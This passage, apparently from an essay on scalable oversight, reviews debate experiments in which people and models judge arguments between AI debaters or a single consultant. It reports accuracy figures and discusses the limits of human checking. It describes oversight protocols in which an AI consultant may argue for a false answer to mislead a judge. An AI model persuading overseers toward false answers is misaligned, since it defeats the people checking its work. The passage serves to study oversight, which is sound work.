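Debate gives judges a reason to look at both sides. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which half of New York University's debate team argued about stories that the judges could not read. Judges did significantly better with two debaters than with a single consultant who might be arguing for either answer. This result is encouraging for oversight by people with little context, but the experiment covered only one kind of question.

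Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger test with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

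The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% could easily be luck, since guessing between two choices gives 50% and each condition had about 100 people. The debate group also began well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

After the debate, confidence-weighted votes by small groups were right 65.3% of the time. Voting accounts for only about four points of the gain over 57.6%, because the votes drew on a larger pool of judges who were individually right 61.3% of the time. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

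Debate helped model judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models were still far more accurate than the people, partly because they already knew more about the topics. The title's contrast between people and models is about how much debate improved their accuracy, so it doesn't mean that a developer would get better verdicts on these questions by using people.

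These experiments used short debates and mostly untrained participants, so better preparation might improve the results, as it might have for the relay. Some human limits would remain. Language models removed most of the relay's reading problem, but it returns when a person has to check the work, since someone who spends a minute on each step can check only 480 steps in an eight-hour day. Judges may also overlook missing evidence, defer to a confident answer or hold on to what they already believe. Code can do some checks, such as whether a quotation is genuine, and a critic can point out omissions. A person must still decide whether the evidence is enough, and crowd experiments remain relevant to that decision however capable the workers become.
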